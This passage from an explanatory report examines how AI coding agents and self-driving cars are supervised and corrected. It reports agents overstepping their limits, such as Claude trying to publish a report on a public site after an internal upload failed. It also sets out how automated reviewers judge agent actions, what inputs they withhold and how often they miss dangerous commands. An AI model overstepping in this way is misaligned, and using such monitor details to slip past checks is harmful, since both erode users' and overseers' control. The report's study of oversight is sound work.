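Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through professional networks, and they warn against reading these figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of supervision. An agent that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer's next message might count as taking three steps, although nobody has approved anything. AI models have also improved a great deal since the survey closed in October 2025.

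*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of the decisions that agents made in large enterprises. About half of the projects were still pilots or proofs of concept. Dynatrace stands to gain if companies worry about oversight, but its result is consistent with the earlier academic one.

Many firms have therefore limited the agent's scope and also kept a human involved, adopting neither strategy in full. For some this is probably the first stage of a plan like Nolla's, but Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Outside programming, few tasks have a quick automatic test of whether the work is correct. A mistake by an AI insurance agent may not come to light until a payment is refused weeks later, and only an expert could catch it before then.

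### Whether narrow products stay narrow

Years before companies sold agents like Fin or Nolla's, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. He thought developers could reach very general abilities by combining services and automating the creation of new ones, without building a single agent with wide-ranging goals. He also distinguished what a system knows from what it does. A translation service, for example, might need to know about almost everything even though it only translates.

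Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that advisory AIs would lose to ones that act. An AI that only advises has to wait for a human, who is slow and expensive, so a competitor that lets its AI act will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than advisory AIs, because a system that learns to choose actions can learn to choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

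The two disagree less directly than their titles suggest. Branwen argues against AI that doesn't act, and his first argument is about autonomy rather than scope. An agent that prescribes acne cream without a doctor's approval is already consistent with it. To predict that narrow products will broaden, one must also assume that customers dislike handovers and that a company can sell more by taking on the next task. Both assumptions are plausible, and Klarna's customers are some evidence for the first, though they wanted a human rather than a broader agent when the agent reached the limit of its job.

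Eye screening has hardly broadened since 2018, but customer-service agents have broadened quickly. Fin, for example, answered questions in 2023 and has since begun carrying out tasks such as refunds in a firm's other systems. Nolla Health's agent is too new to have changed, but the company intends to expand. In 2025 it called its acne app the first in a suite of AI healthcare products. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hoped to treat patients from the age of 13 and saw promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control.

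Much of the difference seems to come from who controls the system's scope. The maker of an eye-screening system needs the FDA's agreement before giving the system a substantially new use. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months, bars Nolla from offering anything outside its proposal, and requires every party to sign any change. By contrast, a firm that runs a customer-service agent can widen the agent's scope in an afternoon by connecting another tool.

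It can do this because the model inside is usually general already. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 17 of 20 teams used proprietary models from the leading AI companies, and 14 did no further training. Their products are narrow because of the instructions, tools and checks around the model. This fits Drexler's point that broad knowledge can serve a bounded task, but it also means that little except policy keeps the products narrow once the pressure Branwen described builds.

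So far, Drexler's picture is the better fit for agents that work without approval. They have mostly expanded one task at a time, and Utah had about 40 more proposals for healthcare pilots to evaluate, which looks like a growing collection of services. His picture would hold even if Nolla treated a dozen conditions, as long as each had its own drug list, exclusions and trial period. It would fail if one agent took charge of a patient's care and decided what to investigate and treat. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, has said he wants everyone to have someone who knows their medical history and is always available, which sounds more like the role of a family doctor than that of an acne clinic.

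## General agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent can attempt almost anything a programmer can do at a keyboard, so its maker can't write a list of permitted actions the way Utah wrote a list of acne drugs. The command that deletes a scratch file can also delete a customer database. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both at first left the agent's scope wide and had it ask the user before doing anything that might cause trouble.

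At an approval prompt, the agent shows a person a proposed action and waits for an answer. The action can't happen until somebody allows it, which in principle makes the prompt a stronger safeguard than a driver watching the road. But the person still has to read the command, understand it and notice when it is wrong, perhaps a hundred times a day. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones in 2026, testers approved most of the dangerous ones. The company has since handed most approvals to a second AI model.

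### What triggers a prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs in a terminal or code editor on the user's computer. When asked to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it can read files in the project folder without approval.

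Claude Code shows the user the proposed command and waits for an answer. The user can allow the command, refuse it or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind. A long command can be hard even for a professional to interpret.

Users can also review the work in larger pieces. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project without changing the source code, then presents a written plan. The user can approve it, send it back with comments or rewrite it in a text editor. After approval, the agent normally carries out the plan without asking about each step, unless the user chooses to check every edit.

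OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, combines approval prompts with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default edit files and run programs inside the current project folder, but it can't write elsewhere or access the network. It asks the user before crossing that boundary or using a connected app in a way that the app labels as destructive.

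The sandbox resembles a geofence, except that the agent can request permission to leave. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in 14, needed approval to leave the sandbox. Many requests are for something mundane, such as a network call or a short script, but each one stops the agent until somebody responds.

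### How users turn the prompts off

Claude Code and Codex both have a setting that removes all approval prompts. Claude Code's has "dangerously skip permissions" in its name, and Codex's is nicknamed "yolo". Even so, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts disabled, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Codex also lets users turn off the prompts while keeping the sandbox. The agent then works without approval inside a fixed boundary, which is narrow full autonomy on a programmer's own machine. Codex's "yolo" setting removes the sandbox too, so the agent has a wide scope and acts without approval.

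Many people keep the prompts but write standing rules that approve certain commands automatically. A narrow rule might allow only a project's usual test command. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages that were almost as permissive. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed all Python commands. One user had a rule that always let Codex start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

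Trębacz and colleagues regard this as a security problem that the prompts helped to create, because frequent interruptions push people towards settings with no protection. Such changes also make a product's default mode weak evidence of how closely people supervise it.

### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026, when Manual mode was still the default, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of what users did. It drew on records of whole sessions from a single product, Claude Code, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude. The sample covered many products but showed only individual actions.

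New users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the company's view, users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

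The study doesn't establish that the interruptions make up for the missing approvals, though that is a reasonable interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase was, and even experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns. The interruption rate also covers all their sessions, so some interruptions may have come in sessions where they were still approving each action.

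People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Most of these interruptions look like ordinary management of work rather than a search for dangerous actions, though some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

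The comparison between new and experienced users may also reflect who becomes experienced. The study followed people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. These questions can prevent misunderstandings, but only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure, so an agent that confidently mistakes a live database for a test copy won't ask.

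### How many actions have a person involved

Across the wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. These figures suggest that most agents in early 2026 had some supervision and did little permanent harm.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying records. They checked the method on internal data and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper bound. The figure could also miss some human review, because a customer might have employees check the agent's work later in a system that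 Anthropic can't see.

Being involved in a tool call is also a much weaker condition than approving that specific action. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Supervision was therefore less common on work where a mistake might be harder to spot.

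Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results and usually restore an earlier version of a file. The share of irreversible actions could be quite different in finance or medicine. The data come from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and they include some security tests that could do no real harm.

### One dangerous command among many

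The February study measured how often people approved and interrupted, but not how often they caught something dangerous. Anthropic tested that in a controlled experiment published in August. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

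The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% once a tester had seen at least 50 prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, and fits what Bainbridge wrote about people who monitor machines. But part of it could come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 of them.

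The artificial setting probably made the human result worse. Testers had no code, data or job of their own at stake, and they may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do much harm. A developer working on a company's live systems has better reasons to read carefully. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged some care. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss about 60%.

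Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a human tester approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so we would expect about 16 refusals if their mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too, so a tired human is a poor backup for the reviewer.

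Results from real sessions are similar, though less clear. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model looked for harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages don't apply to unflagged sessions.

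### Reading a command and reading a plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic believes many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. Nearly all proposed commands are harmless, so an attentive person would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that how closely people pay attention depends on what they are asked to review.

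The user sees a plan once per task. It is written in ordinary language and describes how the work will be done, which the user already has an opinion about. A permission prompt may instead require the user to judge whether one of a hundred similar commands is safe. That takes technical knowledge, and the right answer is almost always yes.

However, users also reject plans to ask for changes, so many of the 39% presumably wanted a different design or had remembered another requirement. The figure is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a risky step in one. Anthropic could test this by planting dangerous steps in plans, as it did with commands.

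Reading a plan carefully can't catch every dangerous action, because some arise only after work begins. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked it. A user who had approved a plan for the internal upload would have had no reason to expect Claude to try publishing the report publicly.

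### A second model as the approver

Anthropic calls the arrangement with an automated reviewer "auto mode". Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except those broad enough to let an agent run any program. It then allows most actions that only read data and most edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer before running it.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it doesn't receive the agent's justifications, because a persuasive but mistaken one might sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages and files the agent has read, since those might contain hostile instructions. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name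 or guessed it.

In the original design, the reviewer works in two stages. A fast first check gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the reviewer reasons through it before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

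The full process missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

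This is harder than recognizing a destructive command. The same deletion can be what one user wants and a disaster for another, and the difference may lie in a few words earlier in the conversation. A careful user has an advantage because people usually know what they meant.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present during a run, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working.

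OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex made 720 requests to leave the sandbox, and Auto-review allowed 713 of them. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

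A Codex user can approve an action the reviewer refused, but only that exact action and for one retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer takes the approval into account on the retry and may still refuse. For some actions, then, a person's approval is now one piece of evidence the model considers. The user can still leave this mode and run the command another way.

Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that the coding tool's own reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Neither this 4% nor Codex's 1% measures quality, because the products send different actions to their reviewers.

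These reviewers are examples of the narrow strategy, since each has one task and only a few possible answers. A company that can't make a general agent reliable enough to work alone may still be able to make a model that reliably judges the agent's riskier actions. It can also test that model on thousands of examples, which would be much harder to do with users at their own desks.

In tests, people or other AI systems tried to fool the reviewers and found weaknesses in both companies' products. Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety.

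### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

To compare the catch rates, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them are dangerous, and all ten go to whoever is checking. As with a supervised car's errors, the number that get through is ten multiplied by (1 − catch rate).

| Who checks | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 10 |
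| Testers after at least 50 prompts | About 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, 52 real cases | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's reviewer, planted commands | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

At the testers' average catch rate, manual approval is only slightly better than no check. The automated reviewer stops most of the dangerous actions even at its lower measured rate. A person who caught nine in ten would do about as well as the reviewer, but would have to be far more attentive than the testers were.

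The reviewer also blocks some actions that it should allow. At the early test's rate of 0.4%, it would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. Roughly four out of five blocks would be mistakes, even though the reviewer would allow more than 99% of harmless actions. Anthropic can accept that many because the agent usually only has to make another attempt after a mistaken block. The mistakes would matter more if the agent had to wait for a person each time.

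The example assumes that people would use the agent just as much without the prompts. If they used it more, more dangerous actions could get through despite the better catch rate. The testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 11%, so the reviewer's advantage would disappear if the agent proposed just under eight times as many dangerous actions.

Usage has probably not grown that much. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that figure doesn't measure the total amount of work. At companies on Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, about 1.4 would run instead of 1.1.

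The growth could be larger for the agent's heaviest users. One engineer at Nuro, a company that develops Level 4 driving software, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. He could not have approved individual commands while he slept, so without the reviewer, that kind of work would realistically go unchecked.

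The total also depends on which actions are never reviewed. Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and Claude Code's skips most edits inside the project folder. If two of the ten dangerous actions were never reviewed, a reviewer that catches 89% would miss about one of the other eight, so about three would run.

### Wide scope with an automated reviewer

Auto mode began as an option users had to enable, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and it has since become the usual starting mode on every plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users the following week.

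This third arrangement has the wide scope of a supervised agent, but no person approves each action. Unlike an ODD, the reviewer allows any action unless it falls into a blocked category or goes beyond what the user asked for. The blocked categories include mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside trusted systems and deploying new software to production. Anthropic therefore doesn't need to list every task the agent may do, but it has to rely on the reviewer to recognize dangers that nobody listed.

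People still supervise at other points. By default, the reviewer blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so someone is supposed to look at the finished code. Reading that code may be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of commands. But Anthropic's experiment didn't test how carefully people read finished code, and their review comes too late if the agent leaked a password while writing it.

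Some users bring the prompts back for particular work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on other people's code before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they are not representative, but their choices are sensible because they focus attention on a few actions where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else.

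Their caution about messages is also relevant to the October expansion. All of Anthropic's published evidence for the change concerns Claude Code, but people use the other Claude apps for many kinds of work. A reviewer that recognizes a destructive command may be worse at judging whether an email is accurate or appropriate, so the 89% catch rate shouldn't be assumed to hold for those apps without a separate test.

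In his post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison agreed that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the planted commands still passed, and he wanted more confirmation from outside Anthropic. He looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which means narrowing their scope. Automated review and narrower scope work well together, since a dangerous action that the reviewer misses can do less damage if the agent has little access.

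Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and acknowledges that switching could be a step backwards for someone who reads every command. The experiment suggests that few people read that carefully for long, but an organization could assign someone to review only a handful of dangerous operations each day. The results for testers who had already seen 50 prompts are weak evidence of how that person would do.

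Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

The 88% figure concerns steering an agent, which is different from approving its commands. A lab could remove every approval prompt and still need an engineer to tell the agent halfway through a task that it has misunderstood the goal. Under the five user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, the automated reviewer takes over part of the approver's job, but a person still acted more like a collaborator or consultant for most of DeepMind's code changes.

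## Correcting failures on the road

Drivers, remote staff and automated reviewers all miss some failures. The harm these cause depends on how soon somebody finds them and whether the fix works. Waymo and Tesla have both had to recall their driving software, and US regulators' files allow a fairly detailed comparison.

### Five parts of correcting a failure

Correctability is how readily people can deal with a failure once it has begun. It has five parts:

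1. **Noticing.** Somebody with the power to act learns of the failure.
2. **Halting.** Somebody stops the failure in progress and keeps other cars from repeating it.
3. **Undoing.** Somebody reverses the harm or, where that is impossible, limits it or compensates the victims.
4. **Repairing.** The developer changes the system so that the failure doesn't recur.
5. **Assigning responsibility.** It is clear who must answer for the failure and bear its cost.

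A strategy can handle one part of correcting a failure well and another badly, because different people are responsible for each part. A driver who grabs the wheel can halt a failure within a second, but the carmaker's engineers may never hear about it, so other cars go on making the same mistake. A robotaxi operator may learn within minutes that its car is blocking an ambulance but have nobody nearby to move it.

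Strength in one part can create problems elsewhere. For example, the wireless updates that let an operator repair every car can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet.

Neither strategy can undo a death or a serious injury. On the road, the ability to undo a failure matters mostly for lesser harms, such as a blocked lane, which a driver can usually clear at once.

### The argument for each strategy

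An operator of driverless taxis has four apparent advantages:

- It owns the cars and can see every trip, so it should notice failures early.
- It can ground the whole fleet.
- It can remove a road or a type of weather from the ODD while its engineers work on a repair.
- It has no driver to blame, so it has to answer for the failure itself.

A supervised car has a person inside who can act without waiting for advice from a remote worker. Wide use of these cars should also expose more kinds of failure.

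All of these claims are plausible, but the documented cases support some of them much better than others.

### What one operator can see

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a side effect, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to make room.

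Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers identified the behavior in October, after the rate of such events rose. Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first known case. No car hit anyone because of the fault.

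This supports the claim that an operator notices failures early. But the regulator learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason the agency opened its investigation on October 17. School districts also recorded violations themselves, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

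Waymo was quicker to report a collision in January 2026, when one of its cars struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, the same day.

Cruise, Waymo's former rival in San Francisco, is the clearest example of how an operator may see a failure and not fully disclose it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it added to her injuries.

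Cruise had video of the whole event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on October 24, partly because the department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video, but in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023, about five weeks after the crash. It never resumed public driverless rides, so the repair got no real test. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

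### Grounding the fleet or shrinking its scope

Waymo's fastest successful correction followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when one of its cars, with no one inside, came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected cars.

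Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6. By avoiding places where the software might fail, it could reduce the danger before the software was able to handle floods. A human supervisor would have to recognize the hazard each time.

Waymo also restricted freeway driving twice that spring after its cars entered construction zones. The second restriction began on May 19, one day after seven cars drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

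Waymo had a similar option with school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could prevent the violations. NHTSA then asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service, though the request covered only a few hours a day.

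An operator's power to halt its cars therefore helps only if the operator is willing to lose the fares or a regulator forces it to halt them. The California department suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

Tesla can also switch off features remotely. In October 2021 it withdrew a faulty test version of FSD within about a day of releasing it to nearly 12,000 cars. This should be easier for Tesla than for Waymo in one respect, because a customer who loses FSD can still drive home. But Tesla would be taking away a feature customers have paid for, and it would have to decide that the fault was serious enough to justify removing FSD even from those who supervise it carefully.

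### One mistake in many cars

Every car in a driverless fleet runs nearly the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the others may too. On April 19, 2026, five Waymos drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. In the Bay Area incident a month later, all seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

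Human drivers can fail together as well, especially when they copy one another, but they do not all receive the same new fault overnight.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, caused another kind of fleet-wide failure. About 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for help than its remote staff could handle. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm. This is cautious for one car, but it creates a queue when many cars do it at once.

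Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and each answer takes one minute. If 70 cars request help at once, they all get an answer within a minute, but if 700 do, the last ones wait ten minutes, and each of them may be blocking a junction.

Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It then said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This may well help in the next power cut, but it would not stop many cars from getting stuck together for other reasons. On July 4, 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show brought part of San Francisco to a standstill. Waymos got stuck in the traffic, and crews had to tow several whose batteries had run out, Silicon Canals reported.

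Stuck taxis are most dangerous when they obstruct emergency crews. Axios (2026) reported that a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance from reaching the scene. On July 8, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported that the agency wanted to hear the companies' solutions by the end of the month.

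Morrison rejected the idea that these were rare edge cases. His objection is reasonable, because a taxi fleet in a large city will meet police cars and ambulances every day. The letter did not lead to a quick, complete fix, since Waymo's encounter with highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco came four months later. NHTSA has also started work on its first new guidance for automated vehicles since 2017. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists emergency responders and remote assistance among the subjects of the guidance.

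Supervised cars have an advantage here because each has its own driver, who can usually understand a police officer's shout or back out of an ambulance's way. Thousands of drivers can do this at the same time without sharing a pool of 70 advisers. Tesla's cars also share software, so low sun can blind many of them in the same way, but their drivers don't all look away at the same moment.

### Whether the driver steps in

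The case for the broad strategy depends heavily on the driver acting in time. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, examined what happened when drivers didn't. It began in August 2021 with 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases:

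| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 500 feet in five seconds, which is normally enough distance for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing attention at the time.

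The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every occasion when a driver stepped in and prevented one, and it can't be used to calculate how often drivers catch failures. It does show that a person in the driver's seat may not act even with several seconds to do so.

Sharing control can also create new failures. Autopilot combined steering with cruise control, and a firm enough tug on the wheel turned off only the steering. In 111 crashes, drivers seem to have done this without realizing it, leaving the car to keep its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes in the group that investigators studied most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Drivers are supposed to correct the system by braking or steering, but here an attempt to steer could itself cause the failure.

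### What wide use brings to light

Wide use exposes many kinds of failure. NHTSA's Autopilot review included steering confusion, crashes into objects ahead, and 145 crashes in which cars lost grip, for example on wet roads.

A company has to find out about a failure before it can correct it. Tesla received automatic crash data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needed a mobile signal and an intact antenna to send the data. NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

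The investigation of FSD in poor visibility shows how slowly information about a failure can travel. Low sun, fog or dust can partly blind FSD's cameras, and the system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD on was involved in a fatal crash in such conditions. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla reported the crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an improved detection system the next day.

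NHTSA opened an investigation that October. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, FSD gave either no warning or one only just before impact. Tesla concluded that the improved system might have affected three of the nine, but NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data had kept it from consistently identifying such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

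On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall, and the investigation was one of three into FSD then under way.

Tesla recalled an early version of FSD in February 2023, partly because of how it behaved at intersections. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2.88 million Teslas, after reports that FSD had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives a total of 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle.

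More fatal crashes came to light in late 2026. In New Jersey, a Tesla crossed a highway median into another vehicle's path, killing a man. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that driver assistance had been on but that the federal record was redacted. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found similar redactions in the records of three more fatal crashes. A system that is on during a crash did not necessarily cause it, but the redactions make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and the agency to judge whether it did.

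### How long repairs took, and whether they held

The table counts time from the first event that the company or regulator identified, except for Autopilot, where it counts from the start of the federal investigation. This makes Tesla's response look faster, because the crashes NHTSA later reviewed went back to 2018.

| Failure | Cars | Start | Repair | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
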